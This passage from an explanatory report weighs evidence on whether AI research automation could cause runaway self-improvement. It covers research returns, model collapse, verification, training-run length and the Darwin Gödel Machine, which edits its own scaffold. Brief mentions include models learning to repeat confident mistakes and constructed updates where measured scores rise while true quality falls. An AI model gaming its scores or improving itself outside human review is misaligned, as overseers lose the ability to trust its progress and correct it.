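| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
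| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These estimates make acceleration plausible but don't establish it. Only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and it depends on how well publications reflect research effort. A narrow count of publications leaves out work in neighbouring fields that helped language models, while a broad one includes work that didn't. Either error can distort *r* if the work wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

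Measuring the improvement in software is just as difficult. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for all stages of development. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the lowest estimate would give an *r* of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and may have made some of the software progress possible.

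### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known objection to runaway self-improvement is that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that fields as different as agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli gives two examples, neither of which can be repeated: developers removed duplicated text from web data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

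People who expect acceleration accept that ideas get harder to find, which is why the equation includes β. Both worked cases assume that ideas get harder at nearly the same rate, but they differ in how much progress the additional labour produces. A discovery in AI can directly add researchers, because a more efficient system lets the same chips do more research, whereas discoveries in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied did not. Evidence that AI research is getting harder therefore rules out a runaway only if it also shows that the difficulty grows faster than the new researchers' contribution.

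Both cases assume that *r* stays constant. A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because no software can be infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the efficiency of AI software could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a millionfold, before it came close to its limits.

How much progress accelerates within that space depends on how far *r* is above 1. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, progress would be more than 200 times as fast after those doublings. With Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07 and a β of 1, it would be only 2.6 times as fast. Becoming ten times as fast would then take about 47 doublings, or 14 orders of magnitude, which is close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, all 47 would take about seven years. An *r* slightly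 above 1 would therefore accelerate progress but probably not cause a runaway.

Progress might also stall much earlier if AI systems could improve only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If training had two necessary parts that each used half of the computing power, and AI research helped with only one, training could become at most twice as efficient, even if that part eventually needed no computing power. Other improvements have low limits. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on the same chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people or programs can check the results easily, such as in making inference more efficient, and less with new architectures. If so, an early acceleration in the easier parts would be a poor guide to later progress.

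### Limits on parallel research

The equation accounts for duplicated work, but it sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. With a λ of 0.7, doubling the workforce makes progress 62 per cent faster, whether the workforce grows from ten researchers to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. The equation therefore implies that a large enough workforce could double the quality of AI software in a minute.

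Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding more researchers cannot speed up progress without limit. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator might let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

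Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, meaning anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as the software Anthropic developed to run teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the technology for using it. Labour was usually scarcer in the past, but that could change if automation suddenly supplied millions of researchers.

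Many calculations in AI research have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish any particular experiment sooner. As the number of researchers grows, it also gets harder for them to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

The outcome of full automation depends on how quickly these limits recede. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual result holds and *r* determines whether progress accelerates. If it improves more slowly, but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing continued acceleration. In Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for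 an explosion.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested their equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold when the workforce grows many times over. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and there is a limit to how fast chips can run.

Trammell offers several good replies. Copies of a model all start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. This could allow a large but one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. AI systems could also get better at choosing which experiments to run, so that progress would depend less on how many they run. At present, the similarity between copies is a weakness. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can change models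 much more than anyone can change a human brain, so Trammell expects that teams of AI systems could eventually think in more varied ways than human teams.

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, and mainly doubts that anyone can predict when. Hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be divided among agents working in parallel. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress in a fixed time. The present limit would be the group size beyond which extra agents add little. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how easily that limit can be raised.

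### More researchers or better ones

Even if these estimates are accurate, they may not measure the right thing. Most published values of *r* use training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on inference efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to run the trained model. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two.

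Tadepalli's estimate comes closer. It draws mainly on the inference computing needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That measure alone gives growth of 1.17 a year in logarithmic units and an *r* of about 1.36. But it rests on a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the result to 1.07.

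The models also assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling research labour. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that doesn't assume this. They multiply *r* by the percentage increase in research effort that results from a 1 per cent increase in efficiency, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1. If a 1 per cent increase in efficiency raised research effort by only half a per cent, *r* would have to be above 2, which is higher than Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models.

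The equation could also understate the chance of a runaway. One brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could, so an improvement in ability could be worth more than the equation allows. Most estimates of *r* also leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds. Ord points out that a model in which AI systems only become cheaper to run describes an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he regards the labour model as something of a lower bound on what could happen. The model doesn't explain how intelligence itself would grow.

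Tadepalli tries to separate the two kinds of improvement by replacing the standard model's single measure of software quality with two. Efficiency is how much research AI systems do with a given amount of computing power on tasks they can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. Tadepalli makes this change because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

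In this model, a runaway requires AI systems to improve quickly in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, they finish their own tasks almost instantly and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the amount of research they can do soon stops growing. Progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

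To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI systems take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before.

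The capability version of *r* is 3.45, while the efficiency version is the 1.07 given earlier. Both are uncertain. When Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, both versions were above 1 in 49 per cent of the runs, and only the capability version was in another 37 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the range chosen for each input. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, and it assumes that METR's tasks are a good guide to the much longer projects in AI research.

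The result is useful mainly for showing what to measure. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

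## The case that language models cannot improve far on their own output

Faster training helps only if each new model can learn something the last one had not learned. People who hold the third view doubt that it can. Language models learn mainly by imitating text, so a successor that imitates its predecessor's text should at best match that predecessor. Progress would then stall however short each round of training became. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which models got worse when trained on their own output.

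### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model of 125 million weights on Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, the fifth generation wrote about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. This decline is called model collapse.

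When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare topics tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model generates 5,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the correct frequency, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. The successor then never learns about it, and neither does any later model.

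In the experiment, each model's output replaces the earlier data, but developers can keep the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 per cent of the original text into each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested this further on models of 9 to 125 million weights trained on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, errors rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. Models trained on an equally large set of purely new stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data was not the main reason. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed set of data and did not depend on humans having written it.

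Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that keeping the old data limits the damage in simple linear models. After round *i*, the newest data make up only about 1/*i* of the total, so their random errors add to the squared error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount and the error grows without limit.

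Keeping the original data does not always prevent all losses. In an experiment with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. A model that avoids collapse has not necessarily improved, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and generated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

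### Imitation and lossy compression

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that language models are lossy compressors and that imitation gives them no direction in which to improve. A lossy compressor makes data smaller by discarding detail, as JPEG compression does with a photograph, and copying the compressed file cannot restore that detail.

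Suppose a model produces texts with probabilities *Q*, and a successor with probabilities *R* learns to imitate them. The successor's average training error is:

average error = *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

*H*(*Q*) is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the successor cannot change. *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how much the successor *R* differs from the old model *Q*, and is zero only if *R* equals *Q*. Perfect training therefore produces a copy of the old model, and when training is imperfect, nothing in it makes the resulting difference an improvement.

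This argument applies only if the new model is trained purely by imitation, on text that comes entirely from the old model. An earlier version, from January 2026, made the stronger claim that models must degrade if the share of outside information in their training shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now consider that too strong. In their model, each round of training closes a fraction of the gap between the AI system and the outside data, and that fraction equals the share of outside data in the round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap still shrinks towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes. The result depends on the sum of the shares over all rounds, so a small share of outside data can be enough.

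The title also refers to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some researchers think language models approximate it. Zenil and colleagues reply that predicting the next token does not by itself involve searching for such programs, although a network could learn to do so. They tested 26 models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences that small programs had generated. The models gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce.

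Zenil and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems could improve themselves, but think they would need to build explicit models of how things work, such as programs or equations, and test them. In their view, the leading systems of 2026, including Fable and Astra, already do some of this and are no longer purely statistical language models. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a kind of system that the leading companies have moved beyond.

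A more general version of the argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the world that the data lack. The theorem is correct but ignores how much computation it takes to use the information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only from the rules and from games against itself, and became better than any person. In principle, the rules determine the best moves, but working them out takes an enormous amount of computation.

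Finzi and colleagues define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation can increase it. Mathematicians learn similarly when they derive theorems from axioms they already know. A model could therefore gain ability from its own reasoning if something separates correct reasoning from mistakes. But reasoning alone cannot supply facts that depend on an experiment nobody has run.

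### What computability theory rules out

No program can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) explains why a program cannot escape this limit by revising itself. If it works out all its revisions from the same resources, the class of problems it can solve in principle stays the same, even if it rewrites the part that makes the revisions. A finite set of training data does not enlarge the class either, because a programmer could have written those data into the original program.

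This result does not limit the speed of self-improvement or practical ability. It does not account for running time or memory, so a problem that would take a computer a billion years counts as solvable, and a terrible chess program is in the same class as a perfect one. Lu states that the theory does not limit practical improvement. A runaway would not require a machine that solves uncomputable problems.

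Lu gives a small example of a system gaining a skill within the class. A teacher has a hidden rule that picks some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether an odd number of them are ones. There are eight possible rules. After three well-chosen questions, a learner knows the answer for every number. But if it asks about 3, 5 and 6, the third answer follows from the first two, and two different rules still fit. A system can therefore pass several different tests without having learned the right rule.

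### Does a system have to understand itself?

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. He thought machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine combined a working body with a tape that described it.

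Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that AI has a similar threshold. They propose that a system might need introspection to keep improving itself without help. By introspection they mean the ability to simulate its own workings and use the result to choose changes. They build on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that some programs can use their own description. Reviewing experiments on current language models, they find only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of what they do, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings or full power to change them.

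Kleene's theorem shows that such programs are possible, not that improvement requires one. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They call introspection a possible necessary condition, and they base their judgement of current models on the models' design rather than on the theorem. Human engineers have made language models much better without a complete description of the models or of their own brains. A model could train its successor the same way, by changing the training and measuring the results.

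### Is there a self that improves?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A model needs a signal that separates better work from worse, and something has to produce that signal and change it when necessary. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise.

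El Louadi (2025) made an earlier version of this objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that even when a model plays against itself or evolves programs, people choose which solutions it can try and how to score them. El Louadi also pointed out that human researchers had produced every major new model design from 2023 to 2025. AI systems have since begun to contribute to training methods. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes one, POISE, that discovers new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models.

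The critics are right that a model does not improve by itself. It is part of a research process that improves as a whole, including people, computers, data and tests. But runaway improvement requires only that this process keep speeding up without more human labour. People can still set the goals if this takes little of their time, and one person can write a test that scores millions of attempts.

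A system can work without people and still learn from the world. Zenil and colleagues imagine one that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its ideas to independent checks. They see the danger in a loop where the same family of models produces the ideas, the evidence and the evaluations. Those models could increasingly agree with each other without becoming more accurate.

### How a test adds information

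The main reply to the third view is that models already learn from signals they did not generate, such as test results, proof checks and experiments. A small example shows how a verifiable reward gives a model information it lacked.

Suppose a model has thought of eight programs for a task, exactly one of which is right, and rates each as equally likely to be the right one. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. If engineers train the model on all eight without checking them, it still has a one-in-eight chance of choosing correctly.

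Now a computer runs the first program against a complete set of tests. There is a 1/8 chance that it passes, which supplies all 3 bits at once. There is a 7/8 chance that it fails, which leaves seven candidates and log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.19 bits. On average, the first result supplies:

1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits

After at most seven test results, the developers know which of the model's eight programs is right. Reinforcement learning can then raise the model's chance of producing that program from 12.5 per cent towards 100 per cent. The model wrote all eight programs, but the information about which one to learn from came from the tests.

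Signals differ in the information they add. A proof checker reveals something that already followed from the axioms, though the model may not have been able to derive it reliably. A test suite can also contain its author's knowledge of what the program should do. A laboratory experiment can supply a fact that nobody knew.

Pass-or-fail results carry little information on average, especially on hard tasks. The average is at most one bit per result, when the model has an even chance of success. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.01 bits. If it never succeeds, the reward gives it no correct solution to learn from. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore work best on tasks that a model can already solve some of the time. Training on these rewards also contributes little to runaway self-improvement unless it makes the model better at new problems.

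Experiments show that a model that gets worse when retrained on its own output can improve instead if that output is checked first. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Without a check, the pictures became much worse. When a verifier rejected poor pictures, the model's final pictures looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic data worked better than the full set of human-written data.

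The verifier can also limit improvement. Yi and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that repeated retraining moves it towards the answers the verifier favours. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. This is a serious problem when one model judges another, but much less so in formal mathematics, where a sound proof checker does not accept false proofs.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can approve every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A check that makes random choices also cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every program.

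This proof allows any possible program and sets no limit on how long it may run. If developers limit the running time and the number of proposals, a computer can test every proposal, but the results are reliable only for the score within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises each time while the system's true quality falls. They do not show that real systems behave this way, but a company that relied on one fixed benchmark for many rounds would have reason to worry.

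### What happens in closed loops

Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers study improvement against a fixed outside measure. Typically, software produces the score and people audit the results. Few systems propose, check and apply their own changes without human review (a closed loop), and even fewer also change their own definition of "better".

The survey ranks the signals by reliability:

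1. Proof checkers and other formal methods
2. The results of running code, such as tests
3. Judgements by trained models
4. A model's confidence in its own answer

Systems with more reliable signals generally show stronger improvement, although Chen and colleagues call this a pattern in the papers, not a measured law. Researchers also prefer tasks they can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviewed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent worked towards a target that a machine could check.

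One experiment in the survey, Mirror Loop, had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. Other studies found that models rewarded for confidence learned to repeat their most confident mistakes.

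An accurate reward signal does not guarantee steady improvement either. In one study of models learning to write code, the reward correctly recorded whether the code worked, but success rates rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, because training became unstable.

A-Evolve-Training, a more encouraging case, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-weight model for several weeks without a person in the loop. It changed the data and training methods, started the runs and selected which results to keep. After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. The system also detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the outside score was not improving, and it stopped relying on the internal score. People had still chosen the goal and the range of methods it could try.

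Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to use one. Nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough to sustain improvement. The survey covers only papers available by July 2026, and companies may not publish their most advanced work.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If models improve most where a computer can check their work, they may improve very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the self-improvement loop could speed up even if AI systems made little progress at tasks like managing a company or advising a patient.

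Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. If algorithms improve twice as fast but each improvement adds only half as much to broad capabilities, those capabilities grow no faster than before. This could happen if further progress required data that are hard to collect, such as records of how complicated decisions turned out years later.

The division is less clear in practice. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration could include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, and that the gains could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. A narrow acceleration could also be dangerous without spreading that far, because some harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, have a clear test of success.

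In AI research, a program can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors, but it cannot easily measure whether a research question is worth months of effort. Salvaggio argues that better results on tasks that a program can check do not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement requires. If those abilities lag, AI systems will have to rely on people for them, or progress will speed up only in the parts of AI research that computers can score.

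## How short the cycle from one model to the next can become

For runaway improvement, the next model has to learn something new in each round, and the rounds have to get much shorter. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that a leading training run took about three months and that one to two years passed between one leading model and the next. Most of a round was therefore spent on research, preparation and testing, which AI systems can speed up. The training run is harder to shorten.

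Suppose a round takes twelve months, including three months of training. If AI made everything except the training ten times as fast, the round would take 3.9 months. Even if everything else took no time, the round would still take three months, so new models could arrive at most four times as often, unless the training run got shorter or improvements could reach the AI systems without a new run.

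### Fast and slow loops

AI systems can improve through several feedback loops, and the slower ones generally change more.

| What changes | Time for one round | What can improve | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Years | The computing power available for everything else | The model's design |
| Pretraining | One to several months | Architecture, broad knowledge and general ability | The chips |
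| Post-training | Days to weeks | Reasoning, use of tools, success at tasks with a clear score | The architecture and most of the broad knowledge |
| Scaffold | Seconds to hours | Tools, memory and the way agents divide up work | The weights |

A developer can update a model's post-training and scaffolds many times between two pretraining runs. Whether pretraining limits the pace of self-improvement therefore depends on how much better AI systems can get at AI research through these updates alone.

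### How long a training run has to be

Developers choose how long to train, and the leading companies' runs can still last three months or more. A longer run usually gives a better model, but it also commits the developer to the methods available when it started.

The research organisation Epoch AI used this trade-off in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) to argue that training runs longer than 14 or 15 months make little sense. A competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the longest runs would stop getting longer around 2027.

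A simple version of the argument considers only algorithms. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date, lasts for a time *L*, and uses the algorithms that exist when it starts. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate *g*, the amount of effective training is proportional to:

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, while the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse algorithms. Their product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*, which is 1.44 times the doubling time of efficiency.

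If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the earlier worked cases, the best length for a training run is about six and a half months. A nine-month run would do slightly worse than a six-month run that started three months later. The later run's algorithms would be 1.59 times as efficient, so its six months would achieve as much as about nine and a half months of the earlier run. Faster progress gives developers a reason to shorten their runs. If efficiency doubled every month, the best length would fall to about six weeks.

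Still, a run can't become arbitrarily short. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Even at one second a step, the 450,000 steps in the largest K2-Horizon model's main phase of pretraining would take more than five days. Developers can use fewer steps with more text in each, but beyond a certain point adding more text helps very little. Better algorithms can reduce the number of steps. AI has also begun to speed up the steps themselves, with Google's AlphaEvolve cutting a Gemini model's training time by about 1 per cent.

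### Would retraining block a runaway?

In a rough note, Forethought tried to estimate how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress once AI systems did all the research. It started with a case without retraining, where its central estimate was that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast.

If each round includes retraining, a developer can halve its length only by halving both the time spent improving the software and the time spent training the new model. Five doublings of efficiency make the research twice as fast. The developer can then use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

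Retraining always adds one to the number of efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of progress, so it matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate fastest. In the earlier worked case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Retraining raises this to 3.6, which is 39 per cent more. With Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07 and a β of 1, the number rises from 14.3 to 15.3, only 7 per cent more. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would make it two.

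This calculation assumes that research stops during training. In practice, companies work on the next model while they train the current one, so the delay could be smaller. But the calculation also assumes that halving the computation halves the time. If the steps of a training run can't happen fast enough to allow this, Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more.

The same analysis includes a spreadsheet model with a larger delay. It assumes that AI suddenly takes over all the research when a training run still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half of the computing power goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The model then calculates how long capability takes to reach infinity, which stands in for the point where real progress would hit some limit.

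| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Software also improves faster at first in the lower rows. Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30. The original 100 days of training cause much of this delay. After 60 days, each new unit of computation is worth four original units, but the total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold.

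The 20 per cent estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the last of the research. The spreadsheet assumes that companies don't shorten them. By late 2026 AI was taking over research gradually, which fits the 20 per cent estimate, but the longest runs were still no shorter than in early 2025, as the spreadsheet assumes. If the runs stay that long until research is fully automated, the spreadsheet will be the better guide.

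Even the spreadsheet may underestimate how long training takes. In its model, each new algorithm builds on all earlier training, but a new architecture usually means starting again from scratch, which would take longer. Training time also never reaches a minimum in Forethought's calculation. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum would rule out infinite growth, though not a runaway.

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months if it starts with three-month training runs. An explosion could finish sooner if training runs had already fallen to a month or less, or if AI systems could improve a great deal without retraining. The spreadsheet doesn't include the second possibility.

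### Gains without new pretraining

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) covers ways to improve a model without repeating an expensive training run, such as better prompts, access to tools, scaffolds, and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, the paper estimates how much more training computation would have raised the model's benchmark score by the same amount. If a scaffold helps as much as five times the training computation would have, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

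Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Those that required extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. But each figure applied only to the benchmark the team used to measure it, and the gains from different techniques do not simply multiply.

Since then, post-training has become far more important. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that after these models appeared, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found both a one-time jump in ability and improvement two to three times as fast.

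The faster trend matters more than the jump because it suggests that developers kept finding improvements, whereas a trick that works only once could have produced the jump. However, reasoning models also benefited from more computing power and newer pretrained models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of post-training.

OpenAI's data come closer to doing so. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of 13 of its pretrained models on internal company code that they had not seen in training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. If perplexity is a fair measure of pretraining, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages.

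*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from the same data, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining results were roughly the same, but GPT-4o's overall capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period, which can distort comparisons between older and newer models, and it acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. Even so, the contrast between nearly level pretraining scores and much better finished models is large, and it's the best evidence so far that a company can make rapid progress for years without much better pretraining.

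Then pretraining started to improve again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Post-training had not made pretraining unnecessary. The slow loop could deliver large improvements within a year, although the figures don't show whether the improvements came from shorter runs, larger runs or better methods.

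It is also unclear whether post-training had begun to run out of improvements by then. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone might turn today's pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human, which could then find further ways to improve. But they say they don't know how far progress in post-training depends on better pretraining.

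This uncertainty matters for proposals to slow AI down. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits to perplexity and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. A company that stopped at the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could keep improving its models.

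### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The best-known agent that rewrites its own scaffold is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead and keeps an archive of variants, similar to a population in evolution.

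It began with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold with two tools. One tool ran commands and the other viewed and edited files. Each round then had four steps:

1. A selection program chose an agent from the archive. It favoured agents with high scores and agents that had produced few descendants so far.
2. A language model examined records of that agent's failed tasks and proposed a change to its scaffold.
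3. The agent edited its own code to make the change, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks. If it still worked and could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive was useful because a change that lowers the score can lead to a better design several rounds later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and learned to write several solutions and choose among them. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, so the system averaged almost six rounds a day.

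The language model's weights stayed the same throughout. The researchers also fixed the selection program and the tests, so the system could not change how its progress was measured.

There was some evidence of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote every change instead of letting each new agent edit itself, and progress levelled off at a lower score. The improved agents were therefore better at making improvements, unlike the models in Ling and colleagues' weight-editing experiment. Coding suits this approach unusually well because an agent that edits its scaffold does the same kind of work that the benchmark tests.

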